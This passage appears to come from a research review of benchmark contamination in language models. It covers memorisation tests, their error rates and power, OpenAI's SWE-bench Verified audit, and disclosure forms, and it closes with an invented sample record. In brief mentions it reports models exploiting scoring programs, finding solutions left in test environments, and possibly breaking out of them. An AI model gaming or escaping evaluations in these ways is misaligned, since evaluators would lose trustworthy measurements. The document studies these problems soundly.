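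A simpler comparison makes small changes to a dataset that should not affect a model's accuracy. When Bordt, Nori and colleagues changed a few digits and reformatted the tables, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's accuracy fell by an average of 6 points on memorised datasets, with no such drop on unseen ones. Strictly speaking, neither comparison tests for memorisation. A paper that reported only a ConStat result might therefore break the proposed rule, even though it would give readers the figure they most want.

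Authors can also combine methods. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used Min-K%, the order test and TS-Guessing to look for uncontaminated model-benchmark pairs. With 14 models and four benchmarks, there were 56 pairs, each with up to three results to interpret.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is probably the best-known benchmark to lose a developer's support after such tests. It is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, whose official fixes are public. The model gets the description and the code from before the fix, and its repair must pass tests that it cannot see.

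OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter of that name in its written reasoning, and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

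OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, official fix and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could change its instructions and questions, write the opening words of the model's reply, and adapt to earlier answers.
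3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much.
5. OpenAI staff reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

The leak check was essential because GPT-5 had the answer and could easily have included part of it in a question.

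OpenAI published one example for each model. Gemini's is the most convincing. When given only a task identifier and asked for the task's text and fix, Gemini reproduced details of the description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It wrote the same two lines of code as the official fix, including a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. GPT-5.2 put the lines earlier in the function than the official fix does, although OpenAI calls the output the exact fix.

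Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code that a fix had removed from Astropy, an astronomy library, along with the comment above them. This is clear evidence that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix, because the lines were in the old code and the prompt described the change.

All three models could have learned these details from the projects themselves rather than from a copy of the benchmark. The scores would be suspect either way, but contamination from the projects would be derivative rather than direct.

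OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro for now. Anthropic was still reporting SWE-bench results in April 2026, with the memorisation screens described earlier.

OpenAI's other reason, besides contamination, was that some tasks were flawed. Its engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct repairs, for example because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. These flaws make memorisation more useful, because a model that has memorised the original fix may be able to supply the name. If the 82 tasks were impossible without such knowledge,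 a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence for any of the models. It also gave no results for control tasks that the models could not have seen, which would have shown how often 15 turns of persistent questioning produce a convincing guess. It mentions evidence that models do better on problems they have seen but gives no figures, so a reader cannot tell whether memorisation added one point to the scores or twenty. The examples establish that the models had memorised some material, but not OpenAI's stronger claim that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful progress in real-world software development. The faulty tests make that claim more plausible.

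### Access and cost

Researchers can use the probability-based tests on a closed model only if the service returns probabilities for text they supply, not just for the model's own replies. Shi and colleagues could test GPT-3 this way in 2023, but Maini and colleagues assume that ordinary users lack such access and that a court or other arbiter would have to obtain it. Anyone with enough computing power can run all of these tests on an open-weight model. The costs below are rough figures for one model and one dataset.

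| Test | Works on closed models? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Completing items | Yes | 10 short queries, plus 10 for the judge |
| Guessing hidden options or words | Yes | 1 short query per guess |
| Reproducing table rows | Yes | 1 short query per row or value |
| Order test | Only with token probabilities | Under half an hour per file for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Min-K% | Only with token probabilities | 1 run per item, plus known texts to set the threshold |
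| CoDeC | Only with token probabilities | 2 runs per item, for about 100 items |
| Dataset inference | Usually only with token probabilities | Many scores for each of about 1,000 texts, plus a matching unseen set |
| ConStat | Yes | About 20 other models run on two benchmarks, one of which may have to be created |
| Repeated questioning, as in OpenAI's audit | Yes | Up to 15 turns per item, plus a questioning model and judges |

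## What a test result shows when training data is undisclosed

Researchers usually check a memorisation test on models whose training data is public. They run it on some texts that were in the data and some that were not, and count the errors. Nobody outside the developer can do this when the data is secret, so an author who tests such a model doesn't know how often the test gives wrong results for it.

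### No way to count the errors

Developers usually do not disclose their models' training data. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024, none of the developers had done so.

*BenchChecker* (2026) is a method for assessing bug-fixing benchmarks. Its first stage tests whether a model was trained on the software projects behind two benchmarks, one of them SWE-bench Verified. Every closed model in the study tested positive. This is plausible because all the projects are popular open-source libraries, but the paper concedes that nobody can verify it, since a developer may leave out even a popular project, for instance for licensing reasons. Without that verification, the results for closed models can't distinguish an accurate test from one that flags everything.

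Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why the false positive rate is so hard to establish. They have copyright disputes in mind, where a writer wants to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on some text x. If the test gives model f the score T(f, x), and scores in a range S count as positive, the false positive rate is

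FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], taken over models f trained without x.

To measure how often a memorisation test gives a false positive, outside researchers would have to train the same model many times without the tested data and count the positive results. They know neither the training data nor the exact procedure, and they could not afford the computing even if they did.

The usual substitute is to keep the one model and run the test on other texts that it cannot have seen. This measures how often the test wrongly flags those texts, which can differ from how often it would wrongly flag the text in question, x. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an extreme example in which half of all models trained without x happen to predict x very well, but no model predicts any other unseen text well. The test then never raises a false alarm on the other texts, but it wrongly flags x for half of the models trained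 without it.

The texts used for comparison tend to differ from the benchmark, because researchers often choose texts written after the training cutoff. A positive result may then reflect the age of the texts rather than memorisation, as it often did with Min-K% on Wikipedia articles.

Zhang, Das and colleagues object even to copyright tests that compare a published text with similar texts the writer kept private. Other people quote and discuss a published text, so a model may learn from their pages without being trained on the original. This objection has less force for benchmarks, because a reader of a score wants to know whether the model saw the questions and cares little whether they came from the official file.

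A test can guarantee a low false positive rate if the benchmark's makers randomised part of the published file before the model was trained. Suppose they draw one of N possible identifiers at random and print it in the file. If a model was not trained on the file, the printed identifier is no more likely than any other to be among the k identifiers to which the model assigns the highest probability. The false positive rate is therefore at most k/N, or 0.1% with 1,000 identifiers and k = 1. The same reasoning applies to the order test if the makers shuffled the items. Neither test can give this guarantee for a benchmark that is already online without such randomisation.

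### Three cutoff dates for one model

Text published after a model's training cutoff can be treated as unseen only if the cutoff date is right. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no published cutoff, and in such cases *BenchChecker* assumes one three months before release. Angulo and colleagues point out that training after the main stage makes even a stated cutoff less exact.

Researchers have tried to infer a model's training cutoff from its behaviour. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, *LLMLagBench* reports three different dates. OpenAI declares July 2024, the model outputs September 2021 when prompted for its cutoff, and its answers about dated events become unreliable after September 2023. *Dated Data* found two causes of such gaps in open training corpora: new web crawls contain a lot of old material, and developers remove duplicates imperfectly.

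Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared models' knowledge with their claims about it, using 2,226 dated facts about US prices, interest rates and shares. GPT-5 correctly answered 76% of the facts that could not be guessed from simple patterns, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Yet it claimed to know only 38% of the facts, and it correctly answered 61% of those it claimed not to know. Asking a model whether it has seen something is evidently a poor test of memorisation.

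The mismatch was different for Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021 although its developer states a cutoff of December 2023. A benchmark from 2022 may still be unsafe to use with it, because the model may have been trained on plenty of text from that year but retained little about share prices. A measured cutoff shows when a model's knowledge of one kind of fact ends, which can be well before its training data ends.

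### Three tests on 25 models

The best evidence on error rates comes from models whose training data is at least partly known. In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues tried three of the methods described earlier (dataset inference, its variant with generated comparison text, and CoDeC) on 25 such models of up to 27 billion parameters. Earlier studies had mostly tested these methods on large, uniform corpora and on models with a single stage of training. Zarzecki and colleagues used datasets about the size of a benchmark, and 21 of their models had been further trained to follow instructions. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct.

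| Method | Correct results | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Mistook differences between two portions of a benchmark for exposure, and missed exposure to small datasets |
| Dataset inference with generated text | 25 of 47 (53%) | Had too little text to generate a realistic comparison set |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Could not tell the portion used in training from the unused one |

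These counts treat an inconclusive result as incorrect. The researchers also ran each method with default settings, so careful tuning might have done better.

Dataset inference worked well when it had a suitable comparison set. On Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile, it found 12 of 16 cases of exposure and raised no false alarms on 16 held-out sets. On OLMo 2, it wrongly flagged all three versions as trained on the training portions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading benchmark. The researchers had used each benchmark's test portion as the comparison set, and the two portions probably differ in difficulty or style. Authors will often be tempted to do the same, since the other portion may be the only similar text they have. On seven medical models, the method never detected that they had been trained on MedQA's training questions.

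Across the whole study, the variant with generated text found 1 of the 19 cases of exposure it was tested on. It was right in 13 of 15 cases on OLMo 2, but 12 of those 15 datasets were clean and the method rarely reported exposure. The text generator was trained on only 2,000 documents per dataset, and a classifier could easily distinguish its output from real text. With generators trained on nearly the full corpora, which are far larger than a benchmark, the number of correct results on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

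CoDeC flagged all 32 Pythia sets, though only 16 had been in the training data. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, it cleared the training portion of GSM8K, which the developers had used to train the model, and flagged the test portion, which they had kept for evaluation. The method is more useful for showing roughly which kinds of text are familiar to a model, since on average it gave higher scores to sources used in pretraining than to benchmarks used only for evaluation.

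Zarzecki and colleagues then applied dataset inference and CoDeC to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is partly undisclosed. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K's training portion, and its CoDeC scores were also lower. The researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that portion. The agreement between the two methods gives this inference some support, but dataset inference had earlier missed MedQA in all seven models.

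### A test that needs only text

Authors who use a closed model usually cannot get the token probabilities that these three methods need. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe a version of CoDeC's idea that uses only the model's text output:

1. Take about 100 documents from the dataset, and for each one find the three most similar other documents in the same dataset.
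2. Choose up to 16 places in the document where the preceding words also occur in the similar documents.
3. At each place, give the model the true text up to that point and record whether it produces the right next token.
4. Do the same again with extracts from the similar documents in front.
5. Count the places where the extracts turned a wrong token into a right one (n₊) and those where they turned a right token into a wrong one (n₋).

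The score is the share of changes for the worse:

S = n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

As with CoDeC, a high score suggests exposure. In one patent from Pythia's training data, the extracts corrected 2 tokens and spoiled 11, so S was 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, so S was 0.09. Lau and colleagues count a dataset as exposed if its score is above a threshold, which they set for each model from the other models' scores on unseen datasets.

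On 11 open models of 125 million to 14 billion parameters, the test detected 116 of 129 exposed datasets (90%) and flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones (5%). The best earlier text-only method in the comparison detected 51. The test worked about as well on eight models that had been trained further after pretraining, where it detected 81 of 90 exposed datasets (90%) and flagged 8 of 128 unseen ones (6%).

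These rates are impressive for such limited access, but the comparison made detection easier. The exposed datasets were samples of large corpora such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and the unseen ones were mostly newer and of other kinds. A classifier could partly separate the two groups from the texts alone. So Lau and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a random selection from 16 datasets. In that experiment, the detection rate fell to 68% at the same false positive rate of 5%.

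The test did not work on five commercial models. It required the model to continue the document, but for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 93% of the replies without extracts were in the voice of an assistant. Opus 4.5 got the highest possible score on MATH-500, but that score rested on three changed tokens in a single document, so it does not prove memorisation.

Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but datasets they had very probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. Two of these three models have no published cutoff, so they may have seen some of the 2026 material. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five models, but few people would conclude from this that none of them had seen it. Lau and colleagues suggest that models this capable already predict most tokens of such text correctly, which leaves few changes to count.

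The testing cost at most $133 in total, but the test requires a service that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply. Some providers have withdrawn that option for newer models.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose, generously, that the rates of 90% and 5% did apply to a closed model. How likely is it that a dataset with a negative result was exposed anyway? The answer depends on how likely exposure was before the test. If s is the detection rate and q the false positive rate, then

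odds of exposure after a negative result = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − q).

With the exact figures from the study the last factor is about 0.106, so a negative result reduces the odds to roughly a ninth.

If 900 of 1,000 datasets had been exposed, the test would flag about 809 of them and miss 91. It would also flag 5 of the 100 clean datasets and leave 95 unflagged. Of the 186 datasets with a negative result, 91 (49%) would have been exposed. If only half of the 1,000 had been exposed, that share would be about 10%. The table also gives the shares for the lower detection rate of 68%.

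| Exposed before the test | Exposed among flagged datasets | Exposed among unflagged datasets | Exposed among unflagged datasets, at 68% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 99% | 49% | 75% |

Nobody knows how likely it is, before testing, that a closed model trained on a given benchmark, but the probability is surely higher for a benchmark that people have copied across the web for years than for one published last month. A negative result is therefore least reassuring for the old, popular benchmarks that readers worry about most. Positive results for obscure datasets need caution, because if only a tenth of such datasets were in the training data, a third of the positive results would be false.

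### How much exposure a test can miss

The rates above are for datasets drawn entirely from the training data or entirely from outside it. A model may have seen only some of a benchmark's items, which is harder to detect. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how a test's power (its chance of detecting exposure that has occurred) depends on the fraction of items exposed.

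Suppose the test gives every item a score, such as the average log-probability of its tokens. The strength of the test is

e = |mean score of seen items − mean score of unseen items| / standard deviation of the scores of unseen items.

If the model has seen a fraction α of a benchmark's m items, the benchmark's average score moves by αe standard deviations. By chance alone, the average of m items varies by about 1/√m standard deviations. The shift is therefore αe√m times the size of the chance variation. A one-sided test with a false positive rate of 5% gives a positive result when the observed shift exceeds 1.645 of these units. To get past that line 80% of the time, the true shift has to be about 0.841 units larger. The smallest fraction that the test can reliably detect is thus

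α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

When Shihab and colleagues trained three small models on four copies each of questions from SQuAD, e was about 0.5. In a separate injection experiment, e was 0.74 for exact copies and 0.34 for copies with the words shuffled. An apparent e of 0.15 from exposure to the answers alone disappeared in a repeat with better controls.

The next table assumes e = 0.5. The third column also assumes that the researcher knows exactly how unseen items score. In practice, the researcher has to estimate this from a set of matching unseen items. If the set has n₀ items, m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). The last column shows the result for n₀ = 250.

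| Benchmark | Items | Smallest detectable fraction | With 250 matching unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 35% | 47% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 22% | 39% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4% | 32% |

The size of MMLU is a great advantage in theory, but most of the advantage disappears if the comparison set is small.

Exposure below these limits can still matter. If a model had seen 10% of a 500-item benchmark, a test with e = 0.5 would detect the exposure only about 30% of the time, even with unlimited unseen items. Yet a model that would otherwise answer 60% of the items correctly could gain 4 percentage points by memorising that 10%.

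The formula is an approximation, and Shihab and colleagues found that it fails when m is small. They used it to predict how many items a test would need to detect exposure of 20% with a power of 80%. In the nine experiments that passed their validity checks, the formula gave between 14 and 72 items, and the actual power was between 1% and 74%. In the eight where they could estimate the number of items needed, the formula typically gave about 60% of that number. Simulating the actual test gave much better predictions, although it also requires items known to be seen and unseen. They have not isolated the cause of the failure, but the formula's figures for small benchmarks, such as 91% for the 30 problems of AIME 24, are unreliable and probably too optimistic.

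Measuring e requires items known to be in the model's training data and matching items known not to be in it. Outsiders generally lack such items for a closed model, so the power of the test is unknown. An author can still calculate the limit for several assumed values of e. At e = 0.1, a test on 500 items could not reliably detect exposure even if all of them were in the training data.

### Many tests at once

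A paper that follows the proposed rule may have to report dozens of results. Suppose it tests 50 pairs of model and dataset, and in each pair the model was not trained on the dataset. A test with a 5% false positive rate will then produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. Running several tests on each pair produces more false alarms. The comparison of 14 models on four benchmarks described earlier had up to three results for each of its 56 pairs, or up to 168 in total. At the same 5% rate, that many results would include about 8 false alarms on average if none of the models had been trained on the benchmarks.

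The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each has to meet a threshold of 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. This stricter threshold lowers the power of each test. The constant in the formula rises from 2.486 to about 3.93, so the smallest detectable fraction for a 500-item benchmark rises from 22% to 35%. Other methods limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs, which is less strict and may suit a long table better.

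In practice, the test's errors are unlikely to be independent. Six of the nine false alarms in Lau and colleagues' main experiment came from the same collection of 2025 patents, presumably because something about those texts misleads the test. If the test flags one dataset for every model, the dataset itself may be causing false alarms.

### Conclusions an author can draw

How much a positive result proves depends mainly on the kind of test. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept the reproduction of a long passage as convincing evidence that a model was trained on it, because the model would otherwise hardly ever produce the passage by chance. If a model completes test items by reproducing long, unpredictable text from them, an author can say that it was trained on that text or a copy of it, but not how much this inflated the score.

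A positive result from a statistical test on a closed model supports only a suspicion that the model saw the benchmark in training. The result is more persuasive if the same test gives negative results on similar datasets that the model cannot have seen. Some tests, such as dataset inference and CoDeC, compare portions of a benchmark or respond to similar text. Authors who use them should also account for differences between the portions and for legitimate training on one of them.

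After a negative result, an author can report that a particular test on a particular number of items found no sign of exposure, and how much exposure it might have missed. For a 500-item benchmark and an assumed e of 0.5, the test would probably have missed exposure of fewer than about 70 items. The author cannot say that the benchmark is clean because, as Angulo and colleagues write, detection can show that something is wrong but "cannot establish that nothing is".

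The possibility of deliberate evasion is another reason for this caution. Shihab and colleagues cite earlier research finding that developers could evade contamination detection with little effort, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could disrupt their test. Neither paper accuses a developer of doing so. Still, a negative result cannot rule out contamination when a developer may have tried to hide it. A long passage reproduced word for word remains good evidence of contamination, whatever the developer intended.

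Some results are inconclusive. The model may refuse to continue the text, or the score may depend on only a few tokens. The score may also fall in a method's uncertain range, which for CoDeC is between 60% and 80%. Or the test may flag material that the model cannot have seen, in which case its other flags are weak evidence. An inconclusive result doesn't change the probability that the model was exposed to the dataset. Authors should report such results as inconclusive, because counting them as negative would make the models that are hardest to test look the least contaminated.

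## What papers report and what a disclosure record could contain

Few papers report the result of a memorisation test, let alone its power, and many do not mention contamination at all.

### Mentions, precautions and tests

*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) examined all 692 papers in the research track of ICSE, the leading software engineering conference, from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 177 reported an experiment with a language model, and 58 of those (33%) discussed contamination as a threat to the results.

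| Year | Papers with language models | Discuss contamination | Use a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | 6 (19%) | 10 (31%) |
| 2024 | 55 | 14 (25%) | 30 (55%) |
| 2025 | 90 | 38 (42%) | 66 (73%) |

Authors now discuss contamination more often, but they have also moved to closed models, whose training data they cannot search. In 2025, at least 28 papers used a closed model without discussing contamination.

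These figures include papers that mention the problem without testing for it. Some of the 58 papers acknowledged the problem and did nothing about it. Only three of the 177 specifically tackled contamination or memorisation.

Other authors took precautions, commonly by collecting data from after the model's training cutoff. This precaution is only as reliable as the stated cutoff date. Some rewrote code so that it looked different but worked the same, removed duplicates, or tested on several datasets, including recent ones.

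Some papers relied on ablation studies, in which researchers remove part of their method and measure how far the score falls. Williams and colleagues accept a fall as evidence that the gain came from the method and not from memorised data. This is reasonable when the versions being compared use the same model, since both have the same memorised data available. But the score may still be inflated, and the removed part may have helped the model recall the answer. The review also lists complex prompts and prompts without examples as safeguards, which seems doubtful, because a model that has memorised a bug fix can reproduce it without being shown an example.

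Williams and colleagues recommend that authors combine several of these precautions: newer data, careful benchmark design, removal of duplicates, testing across datasets, and ablation. They do not list a memorisation test, so their advice, though meant to raise standards, is much weaker than the proposed rule.

*Measuring what Matters*, the largest review of benchmark papers, had 29 experts examine 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Its checklist for benchmark makers includes testing for contamination, but its results do not show how many of the 445 papers did so.

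About 43% of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from earlier benchmarks, so part of a new benchmark may have been online for years. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Authors who do not report an interval for their main score may not be ready to explain the power and false positive rate of a memorisation test.

The review applies its checklist to GSM8K as an example. It recommends adding held-out problems and a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude the file from training. It also suggests that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skipped. That would be a useful disclosure, though it could not cover later models.

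### One evaluation per document

The August 2026 audit by Angulo and colleagues examined what 38 documents disclose about contamination. The documents were 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 19 benchmark papers from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and 7 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the study followed a written manual.

The coders judged only one evaluation in each document, the one behind the first capability score in the main text. This kept a system card with fifty evaluations comparable to a report with one. For each type of contamination, they recorded whether the document fully reported a relevant control, mentioned one without the required detail, or mentioned none. A full report on direct contamination had to describe a specific measure, such as an overlap check, canary strings or a held-out test set. A general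 assurance that the data was clean counted only as a mention.

The manual illustrates the scoring with a system card that reports results on GPQA Diamond. The card gets partial credit for temporal contamination because it states a training cutoff but doesn't relate it to the dates of the questions. It gets full credit for acquired contamination because it states that network access was disabled, and no credit for the other three types.

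The table gives the percentage of documents with a full report, followed in brackets by the percentage with at least a mention.

| Type of contamination | System cards | Benchmark papers | Outside evaluators | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 (0) | 11 (37) | 0 (14) | 5 (21) |
| Derivative | 0 (0) | 0 (21) | 0 (0) | 0 (11) |
| Temporal | 0 (17) | 16 (16) | 0 (14) | 8 (16) |
| Distributional | 0 (0) | 16 (21) | 0 (0) | 8 (11) |
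| Acquired | 0 (44) | 0 (40) | 14 (29) | 5 (38) |

The 5% for direct contamination is two documents, both benchmark papers. The 5% for acquired contamination is one of the 21 documents in which the model could access anything beyond its weights. No document covered all five types.

Benchmark papers disclosed more than system cards did, both about contamination and about other matters. About a fifth of the papers fully described how the researchers had run the model, while none of the system cards did. Angulo and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They think system cards omit such details because the cards cover dozens of evaluations in limited space, not because developers are hiding the details.

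Coding only one evaluation per document probably makes system cards look worse than they are, because the coders ignored any control applied to a different benchmark. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, for example, describes a careful screen for memorised answers on SWE-bench, but under these rules the screen would not count unless SWE-bench was the first score in the text. The zeros therefore mean only that developers did not document controls for the first score they reported.

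The percentages are also rough. Counting one more or one fewer benchmark paper would move that column by 5 percentage points, and half of the 38 documents came from seven organisations. Researchers can also run a check without reporting it. Even so, the gap between these results and the proposed rule is too wide for sampling error to explain.

### What conferences ask for

Authors might report more if conferences required it. NeurIPS already requires every author to complete a checklist, and rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing. In the 2026 template, authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and justify the answer in a sentence or two (NeurIPS, 2026). The questions on claims, limitations, proofs and reproducibility do not mention contamination.

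The question on limitations comes closest. Its guidelines tell authors to point out strong assumptions, including assumptions of independence, and to say how the results would change if these didn't hold. Authors could well mention here that the model may have trained on the test items, but nothing prompts them to, and they could answer "yes" after discussing only other limitations.

NeurIPS also has a track for papers about evaluation and datasets. In the call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) invites studies of benchmark "saturation or overfitting" and new ways to document evaluations, but does not mention contamination or memorisation. The track's reviewer instructions (NeurIPS, 2026) do not mention them either. Reviewers of a new benchmark must assess whether the authors deal adequately with saturation or overfitting. A conscientious reviewer might raise contamination under that heading, but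 is not required to check for it.

The same track is much stricter about describing datasets. Authors who contribute a dataset must submit a machine-readable file in the Croissant format, including fields on biases, limitations and intended uses. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, the track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), offered authors an online editor and a validator, and warned that reviewers would see a flag on submissions without these fields. The organisers rejected papers that clearly lacked a valid file. A program checked that the remaining submissions included the fields, and NeurIPS told reviewers to judge what authors had written in them.

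A conference could enforce a contamination record in the same way, but adding a field to the Croissant file would not be enough, because that file describes a dataset and not a particular model's score on it.

Language-processing conferences that use ACL Rolling Review, a shared peer-review system, have their own checklist for research ethics, societal impact and reproducibility. It draws largely on three checklists from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released and experiments on closed models became common.

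In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published work on cheating in agent evaluations that Angulo and colleagues call the broadest earlier account of contamination during a test. The center distinguished between models that find the solution during the test, models that saw it in training, and models that exploit the scoring program. It also documented cases in which the solution was in the test environment, so disconnecting the model from the internet would not have kept it from finding the solution. These distinctions can help an evaluator read a transcript, but they do not help an author decide what to report about training data.

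### From a registry to a record for each score

In an early attempt to collect such information, the organisers of CONDA, a workshop on data contamination, opened a public database in 2024 where anyone could submit evidence that a model or training corpus contained a benchmark. Sainz and colleagues had called for such a registry a year earlier. Authors could consult it before choosing a dataset, and research groups did not have to rediscover cases that others had already found.

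But a registry contains only what somebody has looked for and submitted. A missing entry may mean that a dataset is clean or that nobody has checked it. New models, which authors most want to test, start with no entries. A registry of models and datasets also doesn't record the details of a particular run, such as whether an agent could search the web.

In a more recent project, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collect information about individual scores. They argue that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and have rarely caught on, so their system assembles each card automatically from existing databases of results and benchmark documentation. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

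The project's reporting framework includes open questions about contamination among the things to do before running an evaluation. Evaluators should explain "what checks estimate pre-exposure to benchmark content" and how the risk affects their interpretation. They can answer in any form, so one might describe an n-gram search and another might write a paragraph about cutoff dates, which a reader would find hard to compare. The system also displays four kinds of automatic signal, covering missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported a score, and conflicting scores, but none is specifically about contamination.

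Angulo and colleagues object to the timing of these questions, because an evaluator can answer them before the run and an agent may still find the benchmark's answers during it.

Automatic collection is also limited to what somebody has published. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their system lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records contained 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in papers that the databases do not cover. But evaluators know the temperature they used and need only write it down, whereas a memorisation test takes extra work. If they often leave out the temperature, few are likely to run and report a memorisation test voluntarily.

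For 98% of the model-benchmark pairs in the system, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Readers usually have no second report to compare with the first, so they depend heavily on what the first one discloses.

### Four fields and an honest "unknown"

The form that Angulo and colleagues propose is more structured. The person who publishes a score completes four fields:

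- **Strata:** the scores for subgroups of the test items, with the number of items and an uncertainty interval for each.
- **Elicitation budget:** the software that ran the test (the harness) and its version, the computing allowed, the number of attempts at each item, and how the evaluator combined them.
- **Contamination controls:** a status for each of the five types of contamination.
- **Regeneration:** whether anyone has published a procedure for generating new items of the same kind.

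Only the third field is directly about contamination. The first two are there because an uncontaminated score can still be impossible to interpret, for instance if the model had fifty attempts at each question. Papers often omit such details. Only half of those in the review by Williams and colleagues gave the settings used to produce the model's answers. The fourth field matters for the future because a reader who can generate new items does not have to rely on the old ones.

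Authors mark each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown, or not applicable. An author who enters "unknown" should add one of three reasons. "Unverifiable" means no author could find out, as with a training cutoff that only the developer can confirm. "Not assessed" means the author could have checked but did not. "Withheld" means the author knows but must keep the answer confidential.

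Without this option, an author who uses a closed model would have to either claim a certainty that nobody outside the company can have or leave the field empty. Readers can't tell from an empty field whether the author considered the question. They can also use the reasons to see who could supply the missing information. For distributional and acquired contamination, an author can usually replace "not assessed" with a result by altering some items or reading the transcripts. For the other three types, the developer often has the missing information. If "unverifiable" appeared in hundreds of papers for the same model, that would be a fairly strong argument for asking its developer to publish an overlap check.

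The form's weak point is the entry "controlled", which is the author's own claim and which readers cannot verify. Angulo and colleagues admit that the form makes missing claims obvious but cannot prevent false ones, and they worry that it could become a ritual. One example record in their own specification, for a clinical genetics benchmark, wrongly marks acquired contamination as "controlled" because the evaluator had switched off the network and read the transcripts. Nobody had monitored whether the model broke out of the test environment, so under the rule in the same paper the entry should be "unknown". The form's validator does flag this record.

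The form also records only precautions and has no place for the test result that the proposed rule would require. Suppose two authors run the same closed model on the same old benchmark, and one of them also runs a memorisation test and finds no sign of memorisation. Both could correctly enter "unknown", because a negative result does not establish that the model never saw the items. Only the note beside the entry would differ. To satisfy the rule, the form would need another line for the name of the test, the number of items and the result.

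### A sample record

Suppose a paper tests one closed model on two public datasets, using a fixed version of the model through the API, without tools or web access. The developer released the model in August 2026 and states a training cutoff of May 2026.

The first dataset, School Physics, has 1,000 problems, which have been online with their answers since 2021. The second, Trial Forecast, has 300 questions about whether a drug trial met its goal. Its makers wrote the questions from entries in a public trial registry and published them in September 2026, after the companies had announced the trial results between June and August.

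The record below is entirely invented. It has the form's four fields, with contamination divided into its five types, and an added line for the memorisation test.

| Entry | School Physics | Trial Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 84% (±2.3) | 61% (±5.5) |
| Strata | Scores for four topics of 250 problems each, with intervals | Overall score only, because most diseases have fewer than ten trials |
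| Elicitation budget | Named harness, version 2.1; one attempt; temperature 0; up to 4,000 tokens | Same |
| Direct | Not controlled: problems and answers online since 2021 | Controlled: first published after the model's release |
| Derivative | Unknown (not assessed): the authors did not trace the problems to their sources | Not controlled: the registry entries are public, though they do not give results |
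| Temporal | Not applicable: no later event settled the answers | Unknown (unverifiable): results came after the stated cutoff, but some came before the release |
| Distributional | Controlled: 79% (±2.5) on copies with new names and numbers | Unknown (not assessed): no altered questions |
| Acquired | Not applicable: no tools or web access | Not applicable: no tools or web access |
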